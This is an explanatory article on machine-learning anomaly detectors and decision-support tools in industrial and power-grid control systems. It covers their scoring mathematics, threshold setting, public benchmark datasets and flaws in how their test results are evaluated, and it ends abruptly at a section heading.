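# AI anomaly detection and decision support in industrial control systems, and how they fail under stress

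## Control systems, and where machine learning is used in them

Industrial control systems run physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the reactors of a chemical plant, and the generators and breakers of a power grid. Engineers call the computers, controllers and networks in these systems operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from office IT. In recent years operators have begun to add machine learning to OT, using programs that infer patterns from past data instead of following rules written by an engineer, as older software does. Two uses directly affect the people on shift. Anomaly detection compares a plant's present behaviour with its past behaviour and flags deviations. Decision support proposes or ranks actions and leaves the choice to a person. Both rely on data from much older machinery, so gaps and errors in that data can make their results less reliable.

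### From a sensor to the operator's screen

In a water storage tank, for example, a pressure sensor at the bottom measures the level by converting the water pressure into an electric current, usually between 4 and 20 milliamperes. If the sensor covers zero to five metres, 12 milliamperes means 2.5 metres. The scale starts at 4 rather than 0 so that a cut cable, which carries no current, is not mistaken for an empty tank.

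The cable ends at a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads its inputs, works through its stored logic and sets its outputs many times a second. The logic might start the fill pump when the level drops below two metres and stop it above four. The PLC runs this logic independently of the control room, so it keeps working if the link between them fails.

A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects readings from remote equipment and sends commands to it. Every few seconds, its server reads the current values from the PLC and adds a time and a quality mark to each. It then sends them to the operator's screen, where they appear beside a drawing of the tank, and to the historian, the archive of readings. Many historians save space by discarding a reading that barely differs from the last one stored, then fill the gap with a straight line when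 someone requests the data later. This does no harm in a monthly report, but it can cause problems for a learned detector, because developers usually train the detector on the archive and then run it on live values, which still contain the small fluctuations the archive removed.

### The same path in a grid control room

A grid control room works with far more equipment, spread over a much larger area. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) handles about 1,250 generating units and 90% of the state's electric load, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). In each substation, a remote terminal unit collects data roughly as a PLC does. Every few seconds it sends voltages, power flows and breaker positions to the control room's energy management system (EMS), the software that staff use to monitor and operate the transmission network.

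The raw readings are not good enough to operate on. Some lines have no meter, meters disagree, and messages arrive late or not at all. So the EMS contains a state estimator, a program that computes the most likely condition of the whole grid from incomplete and noisy measurements. Write x for that unknown condition (the voltage and phase angle at every node), zᵢ for the reading of meter i, hᵢ(x) for what the laws of circuits imply that meter should read if the grid were in condition x, and σᵢ for the meter's typical error. In its standard form the estimator looks for the x that makes this sum as small as possible:

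J(x) = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Suppose two meters measure the same power flow. One reads 100 megawatts with a typical error of 1, and the other reads 106 with a typical error of 2. The more accurate meter's reading gets four times the weight, so the estimate is 101.2 megawatts. A residual is the difference between a sensor's actual reading and the reading a model predicts. Here the residuals are 1.2 megawatts for the first meter and 4.8 for the second. A residual several times the meter's typical error suggests a faulty meter, and the program can drop that reading and recalculate the estimate.

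None of this uses machine learning. The expected values come from physics and a map of the network, so if the map shows a breaker as closed when it is open, those values are wrong however good the meters are. Other programs then use the estimate. Contingency analysis identifies what would overload if a given line or generator failed next, and dispatch software calculates how much each power station should produce.

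### Alarms, protection, detectors and advice

Four kinds of equipment get mixed up in discussions of AI in control rooms, partly because all of them "react to abnormal conditions".

A fixed limit alarm alerts operators when a reading passes a limit set by an engineer. For example, an engineer might decide that 4.5 metres is too high for a tank and enter that figure in SCADA. When the level rises above it, an entry appears in the alarm list and a horn may sound, but the alarm does not operate any pumps or valves.

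An automatic protection device acts on the equipment itself. In the tank, it may be a float switch that cuts the power to the pump. On a high-voltage line, it is a relay that measures the current and opens a breaker, typically within about a tenth of a second of a short circuit, which is faster than any operator could react. Engineers keep protection simple and largely separate from SCADA so that it still works when the rest of the system has failed.

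A learned anomaly detector compares each reading with a prediction instead of a fixed limit. Its developers train it on weeks or months of ordinary data, from which it learns what a sensor should read given the other sensors and the recent past. For example, if the pump is running and the outlet is shut, the level should rise at a predictable rate. If it stays at three metres, the residual (the gap between the predicted and actual readings) grows and the detector raises a flag. A fixed alarm would not go off, because three metres is a permissible level. The detector can therefore catch problems that fixed alarms miss, but a flag shows only that the readings differ from past patterns. The cause may be a leak, a failing sensor, an attacker, or a maintenance crew that opened a valve on purpose.

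Decision-support tools suggest actions based on the state of the plant or grid, often with a forecast of what each action would achieve. One example is GridOptions, a tool of the grid operator TenneT. Much decision support uses only simulation and optimisation, without machine learning.

These tools differ in how much they may do on their own. Some, including limit alarms and most learned detectors, only display information such as a reading, an alarm or an anomaly score. Decision support tools advise the operator. Closed-loop systems carry out their own decisions without waiting for a person. The protection relay and the PLC's pump logic have worked this way for generations, but it would be new to have a closed loop whose logic came from training data and which no engineer can read line by line. A tool can also become more autonomous without any change to its code, because an operator who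 approves every proposal within seconds has more or less closed the loop already.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a detector performs. The detection rate is the share of abnormal samples it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples it flags. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 samples, or about a week of data at one sample per minute.

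| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal samples | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal samples | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Normal samples outnumber abnormal ones by 99 to 1, so more than half of the detector's 189 flags are false even though both rates sound excellent. Real faults are even rarer than in this example. If the week had 10 abnormal samples instead of 100, at the same two rates, the operator would get 9 correct flags and about 100 false ones.

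The second rate determines how many false flags operators have to deal with. At one per cent, a detector that checks 1,440 one-minute samples a day would raise about 14 false flags. Flags tend to cluster, so there may be fewer separate interruptions, but a site with fifty such detectors would still have a problem. Both rates depend on the data used to measure them and can change when conditions do.

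### Three sources of stress

Stress is any condition in which the plant, its data or its staff are outside what the system was built and tested for.

The plant itself may be in an unusual condition. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a case from their own company, PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. In 2022 a derecho, a long-lived line of violent windstorms, left PJM facing 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies and several overloaded parts of the network at once. Its tools and procedures assumed one contingency and one constraint at a time. PJM directed the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers pre-emptively because the risk of cascading outages had risen. Stress of this kind can also develop slowly. When the pandemic restrictions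 of spring 2020 changed how people used electricity, the weekday peak in PJM's area fell by 10.4% on average between March and May, and models trained on earlier years were using outdated assumptions.

The second source is bad data, which can occur even without a storm. ERCOT found that most anomalies in its real-time market prices came from erroneous inputs to its dispatch program. Some of these errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. The document also describes much of ERCOT's archives as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

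The third source is overloaded staff. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of work by the international association of power-system engineers, lists data overload, growing cognitive load and excessive manual work among the difficulties of control rooms. The engineers who maintain the models can be overloaded too. Walter and colleagues point out that a dashboard can show a model getting worse, but only helps if somebody has time to repair it.

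These sources tend to occur together. A storm that puts the grid into a configuration nobody has seen before also knocks out communication links and fills the alarm list, so a tool may be working on its hardest case with its poorest data when the operator has the least time to check its output.

### What operators use now

The public record is fullest for electricity, where grid operators and their associations publish accounts of their own tools. The earliest of these accounts date from 2024. CIGRE's working group surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023, and finished its work in mid-2024. It selected five uses for their maturity and the sector's interest in them: forecasting renewable energy, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, assisting with alarms and reports, visually inspecting equipment, and managing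 congested lines. In November 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. PJM's account dates from the same month.

**Forecasting** is the most established daily use of machine learning. ERCOT uses two forecasting tools, one for the charge remaining in the batteries on its system and one for large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can change their demand at short notice. Every hour, both tools produce new forecasts for the next two hours in five-minute steps, and for the next day and week in hourly steps. Each averages the results of seven kinds of model. For some extreme weather, ERCOT adds a forecast from a separate neural network, which suggests that its engineers did not want to rely on the average alone under those conditions.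 By October 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) had described demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs as the work that AI supports at utilities.

A volunteer machine-learning team at PJM built a model to forecast net interchange, the power that flows between neighbouring grid operators. The model performed exceptionally well on some interfaces. PJM planned to put it into production but ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model.

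**Monitoring** covers very different tasks. The strongest claim that AI is widely used for it comes from T&D World's *Deloitte*, a trade-press account of a survey by the consultancy of that name. In April 2026 Deloitte questioned executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities. The most mature applications were equipment inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management, and every respondent was piloting or deploying traditional AI. "Piloting or deploying" includes both a trial on one feeder and a company-wide system, and the answers are executives' descriptions of their own firms. Most of the uses listed also concern the health of assets, where a false alarm sends a crew on an unnecessary visit, rather than watching live readings for an operator who has to act within minutes.

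Operators are much more cautious about that second job in their own documents. ERCOT lists its detector for abnormal market prices among the techniques it has already deployed, but according to its detailed description, a rule-based model is still in use while the machine learning model is under development. The detailed description is more specific and probably correct for August 2025. Two applications closer to the physical grid, detecting telemetry that does not fit its source and tracing the origin of power oscillations, appear only in ERCOT's list of potential uses, and ERCOT calls its assessments of them preliminary.

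PJM ran anomaly detection on the electrical load at individual points of its network and could watch the anomalies move across the map with a storm. The detector worked, but operators had no use for the results because they gave no guidance on how to respond, and PJM discontinued the project. A similar attempt to find unusual bids in one of PJM's financial markets also failed. It showed only that a bid was unusual, and PJM had no procedure for what to do next. Volunteers also could not watch the dashboards continuously, and changes in the market data kept breaking the displays.

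**Advice** on operations is mostly in trials and demonstrations. In March 2026 EPRI (2026), the research institute of the US electric power industry, presented aLLarMa, an application that lets staff ask a large language model about grid alarms and network data in plain English. A user can ask for all voltage alarms at a substation, or for chattering alarms, which repeatedly switch on and off. These functions display information, but the 2026 version also suggests basic actions, which moves it a step towards advice. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", but the presentation gives no error rates to support this. Anyone can test the demonstration online, but EPRI does not report that any control room relies on it.

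PJM's research on load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the grid, reached the stage of successful tests. The method computes how much load to cut when several constraints bind at once, as in the 2022 storm, and uses a clustering algorithm to offer alternative sets of feeders. Internal discussion at PJM suggested that an operator would still have to verify each plan before it went out. PJM also tested learned classifiers for recognising from outage tickets when new equipment is about to go live, but left the job to people because tickets from different companies needed different preparation.

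ERCOT envisions language models that read grid data and recommend emergency actions, including load shedding, and expects them to make decisions faster and more accurate "under high-stress conditions". In the same document, it warns that such models lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles, and that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. ERCOT does little to reconcile the two passages beyond calling for governance and expert oversight. Because emergencies are rare, they are also the situations with the least data for training or testing the models.

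**Automatic control** by learned models has the fewest examples. ERCOT's table of possible uses across the industry includes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, for frequency control, voltage control and restoration after a blackout, but ERCOT does not describe any of these among its own tools. Agentic AI, software that carries out tasks in several steps by itself, does not necessarily operate grid equipment, so Deloitte's finding that 38% of the utilities are piloting or deploying it does not show that they have automated control. EPRI's Raphson, which EPRI showed alongside aLLarMa, uses a swarm of agents for grid studies. The agents propose a scope of work for approval and then run simulations for planning engineers, so Raphson counts as advice on the scale.

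Several obstacles besides accuracy hold tools back from the control room. ERCOT ranks the quality of its data first, and says adoption has been slow partly because engineers cannot see how the models reach their results. NERC's security standards also restrict ERCOT's use of cloud computing, which machine learning elsewhere relies on heavily. Security agencies have issued guidance on AI in OT. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited "growing dependency" as a risk. An expert quoted by Wilden says most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

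## How a learned detector turns sensor readings into alarms

Developers first train a learned detector's model on data from normal operation. Once the detector is running, the model predicts or reconstructs each new set of readings, and the software subtracts that estimate from the actual readings to get the residuals. It then combines the residuals into a single score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Most designs follow this order, although their models differ greatly and one common type of detector skips the subtraction.

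### Training on normal data

Developers train detectors on normal data mainly because faults and attacks are rare, which leaves little other data to use. A program trained on labelled attacks would also recognise only attacks of those kinds, as Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) point out in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*. Much of the research uses the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small but fully working treatment plant at a university in Singapore. Its public dataset covers 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves that act on the process) over seven days of normal running and four days during which the researchers carried out 36 attacks.

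The developers clean the data before training. In *IstGPT*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2026) fill missing values by linear interpolation, smooth the readings with a moving average, and rescale every sensor to a common range so that a level in millimetres does not outweigh an acidity reading. They then cut the record into overlapping windows at least as long as one cycle of the process. Smoothing removes meter noise, but it would also flatten a fault that lasted only a sample or two. Developers also routinely drop columns that never change. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) dropped seven from SWaT. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a plant detector built this way could not detect a change in the devices those columns record, such as one of them starting up.

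Kravchik and Shabtai's main condition is that the training data include every plant state, and every transition between states, that the detector will later monitor. If the data include no startups, the detector will probably flag even a routine startup as an anomaly.

### From a reading to a residual

Write yₜ for the list of readings at time t and ŷₜ for the model's estimate of them. The residual is

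rₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ

*Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a model can produce the estimate, forecasting and reconstruction. A forecasting model predicts the next readings from those up to the previous moment. A reconstruction model compresses the current readings and tries to rebuild them from the compressed version. This exposes faults because the model has learned to compress normal data and rebuilds anything else badly. But the faulty value is among the inputs, so part of the fault can leak into the estimate and shrink the residual. Forecasting avoids this problem only until the fault has lasted several samples and become part of the history the model uses to predict.

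In the storage tank from the previous section, the pump is running and the outlet is shut. The model predicts that the level will reach 3.12 metres after a minute, but the sensor still reads 3.00, so the residual is −0.12 metres. As with the meters in a state estimator, the residual means little unless it is compared with the usual error.

The developers also run the trained model over normal data and record the residuals it produces. The mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these residuals form the normal reference, against which the detector judges new residuals. The covariance matrix holds the variance of each residual and a measure of how each pair varies together. For 51 sensors, it contains 1,326 separate numbers, and estimates of so many can be unstable. Shi, Xiang and colleagues therefore use a "shrinkage" method in *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), which pulls the estimates towards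 a simpler pattern.

### The squared distance, worked through for two sensors

The standard way to judge all the residuals together is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which scales each deviation by normal variation and correlation:

D²ₜ = (rₜ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (rₜ − μ)

With one sensor, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean, squared. With several uncorrelated sensors, it is the sum of those squares. When the sensors are correlated, the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations that follow the usual pattern and more to deviations that go against it. Shi and colleagues use half the squared distance, which they call an energy, and it ranks readings in the same order.

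If sₜ is the score and τ the threshold, the alarm rule is

aₜ = 1 if sₜ > τ, and aₜ = 0 otherwise

where 1 means an alarm. In the simplest case the score is the squared distance itself.

Suppose two pressure gauges sit at either end of a water main. Changes in demand move both, so their readings have a correlation of 0.9. Measure each gauge in standard deviations from its usual value, which gives each a variance of 1, and let the model be as crude as possible and always predict the usual value. The residuals a and b are then the readings themselves, and the formula reduces to

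D² = (a² − 2 × 0.9 × ab + b²) / (1 − 0.9²)

A reading of (+1.5, −1.5) gives (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45, and a reading of (+2.5, +2.5) gives (6.25 − 11.25 + 6.25) / 0.19, or about 6.6.

If the residuals follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, their squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to set the alarm threshold. *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022) sets the limit for a closely related statistic this way. For two sensors, 99% of normal readings score below 9.21. With that threshold, the reading of (+1.5, −1.5) raises an alarm and (+2.5, +2.5) does not.

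| Reading | Largest deviation on one gauge (99% limit 2.58) | Sum of squares, ignoring correlation (limit 9.21) | Squared distance (limit 9.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1.5, −1.5) | 1.5, passes | 4.5, passes | 45, alarm |
| (+2.5, +2.5) | 2.5, passes | 12.5, alarm | 6.6, passes |

Separate limits on the two gauges would flag neither reading, and a sum of squares that ignored the correlation would reverse the result for both. The gauges normally rise and fall together, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45. A gap of 3 is nearly seven times that and could mean a leak between the gauges or a fault in one of them.

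The reading that passes is more worrying, since it could hide a fault. Both gauges may be high because demand is low, but a failed pressure regulator would also push both up together, and the detector would not raise an alarm because the readings would still fit the usual pattern. A detector can flag only departures from the pattern it learned, and a dangerous condition can fit that pattern. Kravchik and Shabtai make a similar point about deliberate attacks, many of which change a controller's logic without violating the dynamics of the plant. If an attacker raises the level at which a fill pump stops, the tank overflows as physics predicts. A fixed limit alarm would catch that, which is a good reason to keep the old alarms when adding a learned detector.

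### How the main families define normal

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few combinations of sensors that account for most of the normal variation. In the two-gauge example, movement of both gauges together accounts for 95% of the variance and the difference between them for the other 5%. A PCA model that keeps only the shared movement rebuilds every reading as if the gauges agreed. Engineers then calculate two statistics. Hotelling's T-squared measures how far a reading lies from the centre along the combinations the model kept, relative to their normal variance. The squared prediction error (SPE) measures what is left over. If the columns of B are the combinations kept, Λ holds their variances and y is the scaled reading, then, as in *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022),

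T² = yᵀ B Λ⁻¹ Bᵀ y

SPE = yᵀ (I − B Bᵀ) y

The reading (+1.5, −1.5) has a T-squared of 0 and an SPE of 4.5, far above the 99% limit of 0.66 for these gauges. For (+2.5, +2.5), the SPE is 0 and the T-squared is 6.58, just under its limit of 6.63. The T-squared responds to unusually large variation of a normal kind. *Unsupervised High Impedance Fault Detection Using Autoencoder and Principal Component Analysis* (2023) describes the SPE as measuring variability that "breaks the static process relations". Engineers usually want both, and *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) treats a reading as fault-free only if each statistic is within its 99% limit. Using both increases the false-positive rate from 1% to up to 2%, because either statistic can raise the alarm. Ordinary PCA also looks at each moment separately. Kravchik and Shabtai addressed this by joining several consecutive readings into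 one long list, so that the model could detect patterns in timing as well.

An isolation forest separates readings with random cuts instead of predicting them, so it has no residual. The algorithm takes a random sample of normal readings, picks a sensor at random, splits the sample at a random value of that sensor, and repeats this on each part until the readings are separated. It builds many such trees from different samples. A new reading that differs from the rest usually ends up alone after fewer cuts than a typical one, so the score depends on the average number of cuts. Ozbek and colleagues used 100 trees of 256 readings each. More trees add little after a certain point, according to Raeiszadeh, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2026) in *Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments*. Each cut involves only one sensor, which makes the method less direct for a reading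 such as (+1.5, −1.5), whose values are unusual only in combination.

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The middle layer is too small to copy everything, so the network learns to rely on regularities in the normal data it is trained on. Kravchik and Shabtai tried several elaborate versions, but the simplest, with a middle layer half the size of the input, gave the best detection. Unlike PCA, which can only add up weighted readings, an autoencoder can also learn curved relations, such as that between a pump's flow and its pressure. The score is usually the average squared reconstruction error.

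Training can account for less of a detector's success than it appears to. Hartung and colleagues compared 27 methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a test for three decades. An untrained recurrent autoencoder came eleventh. Some of the success on that dataset therefore probably reflects how obvious the simulated faults were, and Hartung and colleagues suggest that synthetic faults may explain the high scores overall.

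A recurrent forecaster, usually a long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads the data in order and carries a summary of the recent past from each step to the next. A reading counts as normal if it follows from the ones before it, so the detector can flag a pump that starts before its valve opens, even though each reading is ordinary on its own. Raeiszadeh and colleagues use such a forecaster and weight several consecutive predictions together instead of relying on one. All such models need unbroken data. A recurrent model of Ozbek and colleagues, for example, works on windows of 30 samples, so after a gap in communications it has no complete window until 30 new samples have arrived.

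Sensor-graph models add a map in which each point is a sensor or actuator and lines join those that affect each other. For every point, the model calculates how much weight to give each neighbour, then estimates the point's reading from the weighted combination. Some models infer the map from the data alone, but according to Zhang and colleagues, such maps often contain spurious links. Their IstGPT uses a large language model to build the map from operating data, technical documents and plant diagrams. On a simulated machine that loads pallets, for instance, it linked the sensor that detects an arriving pallet to the feeder that moves it onto the line. A further stage checks the map for wrong devices, wrong links and faulty logic. Removing that stage lowered the F1 score (which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct) by 50.5% on average, which suggests that the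 unchecked maps contained serious errors.

Rules from process physics need no training at all. For the tank, the rule is that the level changes by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the base. If the pump delivers 20 litres a second into a tank with a base of 10 square metres, the level should rise by 12 centimetres in a minute, which is where the 3.12 metres above came from. Engineers write the general linear version as

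xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + εₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + D uₖ + eₖ

where x is the state of the plant, u the commands to pumps and valves, y the sensor readings, and ε and e noise. The matrices A to D describe the plant (B here has nothing to do with the B in PCA). In a contest to detect attacks on a simulated water network, which Kravchik and Shabtai recount, the winners among seven teams were those who had modelled the network precisely. Few plants have such a model, and building one takes time and close knowledge of the process. A program called GeCo, one of the detectors that Shi and colleagues tested, avoids some of this work by deriving its process models automatically from normal operation.

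### What they need and what they cost

The training times in this table come from Ozbek and colleagues, who trained on the SWaT data using six processor cores and, for the two neural networks, a data-centre graphics processor. Their recurrent network was a reconstruction model, not a forecaster. The time for the sensor graph comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Family | What it needs | Training or set-up |
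|---|---|---|
| PCA | Normal data with roughly linear relations | 1.5 seconds |
| Isolation forest | Normal data | 4.5 seconds |
| Autoencoder | Normal data, tuning, preferably a graphics processor | 117 seconds per run |
| Recurrent network | The same, in unbroken time order | 140 seconds per run |
| Sensor graph | Normal data and a map of dependencies | Up to 7 minutes on average to draw the map, then training |
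| Physics rules | Process knowledge and records of commands | Engineers' time |

The times per run exclude most of the work, because Ozbek and colleagues tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder before settling on one. If each took as long as the final version, the search used about 14 hours of computing. Someone would have to repeat at least part of the search for the next plant.

Running a trained detector takes little computing time by comparison. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) timed several models on the fast messages that protection devices in a substation exchange, where the limit is 4 milliseconds. An autoencoder took 0.039 milliseconds per sample and an LSTM took 1.920, though both would be slower on the less powerful computers in most substations. A random forest, a different tree-based method, took nearly 22 milliseconds, which is over the limit. SCADA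 readings arrive every few seconds, so speed hardly matters when choosing a detector for them. Staff time matters more, because a detector needs the same kind of upkeep as the forecasting model that PJM abandoned.

### From many residuals to one score

A detector can also combine residuals without the squared distance, by standardising each sensor's residual separately and taking the largest. This points to a particular sensor, although that sensor is not always the one at fault. However, the method ignores correlation, so it would rank the two-gauge readings the wrong way round, with 2.5 above 1.5.

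Shi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same residuals from a sensor-graph detector, using data from HAI, a testbed that connects real control equipment to a simulation. One rule standardised each residual, averaged it over four samples and took the largest, while the other used the squared distance. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, the largest-residual rule detected 43.3% of attack samples and the squared distance detected 67.1%, without any change to the model. The rules differ in smoothing as well as in their treatment of correlation, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from accounting for correlation.

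In large plants, the squared distance can miss a large error in a single sensor. If HAI's 79 variables were all uncorrelated, an ordinary sample would score about 79, and the 99% threshold would be about 111. If one sensor went five standard deviations off while the other 78 stayed normal, the typical score would rise to 78 + 25 = 103, still below the threshold. A rule based on the largest residual would catch this at once. Neither rule is better for every fault, and a plant that runs both gets the false alarms of both.

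### Setting the threshold

The 9.21 threshold in the example depends on bell-shaped residuals, which real plants often do not produce. When a valve switches between open and shut, for example, the residuals can be very large for a moment. Developers therefore often set the threshold by scoring data from normal operation that they held out of training, then choosing a value that only a small share of the scores exceed.

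Researchers often choose the threshold using known attacks, which makes their results look better than an operator could expect in a plant. Ozbek and colleagues, for example, picked the value that gave the best F1 score on a validation set containing labelled attacks. An operator with no recorded attacks would have to set the threshold from normal data alone.

The choice of threshold should start from a false-positive rate fixed in advance according to how many false alarms the control room can handle. If staff will tolerate one false alarm a day from a detector that checks a sample every minute, that rate is 1 in 1,440, or 0.07%. A full week of normal data contains 10,080 samples, of which only seven should score above the right threshold, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the seven most unusual minutes of that week. Lowering the false-positive rate also makes the detector miss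 more faults. In the two-gauge example, cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the threshold from 9.21 to 13.8, and the detector then misses every fault that scores between those values.

Even a carefully chosen threshold may produce more false flags on new data than intended. Shi and colleagues used held-back normal data from HAI to set a threshold that 0.5% of normal samples would exceed, but 2.19% exceeded it in the test recordings. At that rate, a detector that checks one sample a minute would raise about 32 false flags a day instead of 7.

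### Where the pipeline can break

When a detector misses a fault, an engineer cannot tell from the missing alarm alone which step failed. Shi and colleagues locate failures in the normal reference, the model, or the scoring and alarm rules, so the engineer has to check the reference, the model, the score and the threshold.

The reference fails when it no longer describes the plant. If a new branch on the water main reduced the correlation between the two gauges from 0.9 to 0.5, a reading of (+1, −1) would become unremarkable, with a true squared distance of 4. Under the old reference, the distance would still be calculated as 20, and the detector would raise an alarm. The model fails when it reproduces a fault so well that almost no residual remains, as a forecaster may do with a sensor that drifts slowly. The score can hide one large residual by combining it with dozens of ordinary ones.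 Even when the score separates faults from normal operation well, a badly placed threshold can cause missed faults or false alarms.

Reducing a detector's prediction error can lower its detection rate if the reference is also recalculated. Shi and colleagues added a small trainable component to the HAI detector, which reduced its prediction error on normal data by 27.3%. With the false-positive rate again held at 1%, the detection rate rose from 67.1% to 72.1% when they kept the original reference, but fell to 50.4% when they recalculated the reference to match the improved model.

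## What test results say about detection in a real plant

Most published detection rates come from a few public datasets, because companies rarely release data from their own plants. In nearly all of these datasets, researchers built or simulated the plant and staged the faults or attacks. A high score shows that a detector can find those events in that system, which may differ from a working plant in ways that affect detection.

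### The public test sets

Five test sets appear again and again in the research.

| Test set | System | Abnormal data |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Small working water treatment plant | Staged attacks |
| WADI | Water distribution testbed | Staged attacks |
| HAI | Real control equipment connected to a simulation | Staged attacks |
| BATADAL | Simulated water network | Simulated attacks |
| Tennessee Eastman | Simulated chemical plant | Simulated faults |

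SWaT, WADI and HAI are purpose-built testbeds whose own operators carried out the attacks, as Blakely (2026) points out in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*. BATADAL is the water-network contest from the previous section.

Tennessee Eastman, a simulated chemical plant, dates from 1993. Until recently it provided the only fairly large dataset for developing learned detectors for chemical processes, according to *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025). The version that Hartung and colleagues used in their 2023 comparison has 20 kinds of fault, each simulated 500 times from different random starting values. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026), Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues explain why these faults are easy to find. Many are step changes that last until the end of the run. The simulated plant also has a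 single operating point, and its sensor noise is roughly 0.1%, compared with 0.5 to 2% in a real distillation plant.

Two pressure plots in their *Supporting Information* (2026) show the difference. In the simulated fault, the pressure drops sharply, overshoots, oscillates and settles at a new level. In the real one, it drops slightly, becomes more variable and then recovers.

Few researchers test a new detector on more than one or two systems. In *SoK*, Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues reviewed research on detecting intrusions in industrial systems and found that publications used 1.3 datasets on average. The field produced 130 new detection approaches in 2021 alone.

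### Testing on familiar attacks

Some developers train their detectors on labelled attacks as well as normal data. They often split one recording at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the same types of attack appear in both parts. Detection rates above 99% were common under this procedure.

In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) measured how well detectors flag kinds of attack that are missing from their training data. They used a recording of 274,628 network packets from a gas pipeline system with one pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the packets came from attacks, which fell into 35 types in seven categories. They left out one category at a time, retrained three published detectors and counted how many packets of the missing category each detector still flagged.

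A random forest flagged 97.8% of the packets with malicious parameter commands when its training data included every attack category, but only 2.2% when that category was left out. A recurrent network's detection rate for malicious commands that change a device's state fell from 90.3% to 6.3% when those commands were left out of its training data. Both detectors still flagged nearly all packets with malicious function codes without having trained on any, but a third detector, a support vector machine, flagged only 54.1%.

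Three attacks that replaced the pressure reading with random values help explain these results. Two sent values far outside the normal range, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors caught them whether or not the training data included them. The third mostly sent plausible values, such as 7.52, and all three detectors did much worse on it when it was missing from the training data. Without training on these attacks, the detectors did worst on the one for which a plant would most need them, since a fixed limit alarm would also have caught the out-of-range values.

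These results do not carry over directly to the detectors in the previous section, which train on normal data alone and so cannot memorise attacks. Kus and colleagues note that such detectors generally miss more attacks and raise more false alarms in published tests. Part of that gap may exist only because the detectors they were compared with had trained on attacks like those in the tests. The study also covers just three detectors and one small system. Kus and colleagues tried to add four more detectors, but the only author who replied had no code, and their own reconstructions did not reproduce the published results.

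Later work from the same research group reached similar conclusions. In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?* (2022), Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues found that simple detectors could match complex ones on four industrial datasets. Lamberts and colleagues found that researchers were using public datasets more often but had hardly adopted newer, less ambiguous performance measures. Wolsing, who worked on all three studies, wrote a dissertation on the wider problem, *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (2026).

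### Crediting a whole event for one flag

Point adjustment is a scoring rule that counts every sample of an attack as detected if the detector flagged at least one. Under this rule, random guessing can score like an excellent detector.

Most studies report the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false flags and FN the number of abnormal samples without a flag. Suppose a plant takes a sample every 30 seconds, which makes 2,880 a day, and an attack lasts one hour, or 120 samples. A program ignores the data and flags one sample in a hundred at random. It raises about 28 false flags during the day and, say, one flag during the attack. Its F1 score is 2 / (2 + 28 + 119), or about 0.01. With point adjustment, the single flag counts as 120 correct ones, and the score rises to 240 / (240 + 28), or about 0.90. The chance that at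 least one random flag falls within the attack is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or 70%.

The rule is reasonable in that an operator may need only one alarm to start investigating, but it counts hits by event and false alarms by sample, which favours long attacks and frequent flags. Hartung and colleagues avoided this bias in their 2026 study by giving credit in proportion to how much of each event the flags overlapped. Blakely counted every sample separately, which is stricter. Under that method, a 10% detection rate could still mean 12 flags during an hour-long attack, which an operator might well notice.

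### Setting the threshold with the answers

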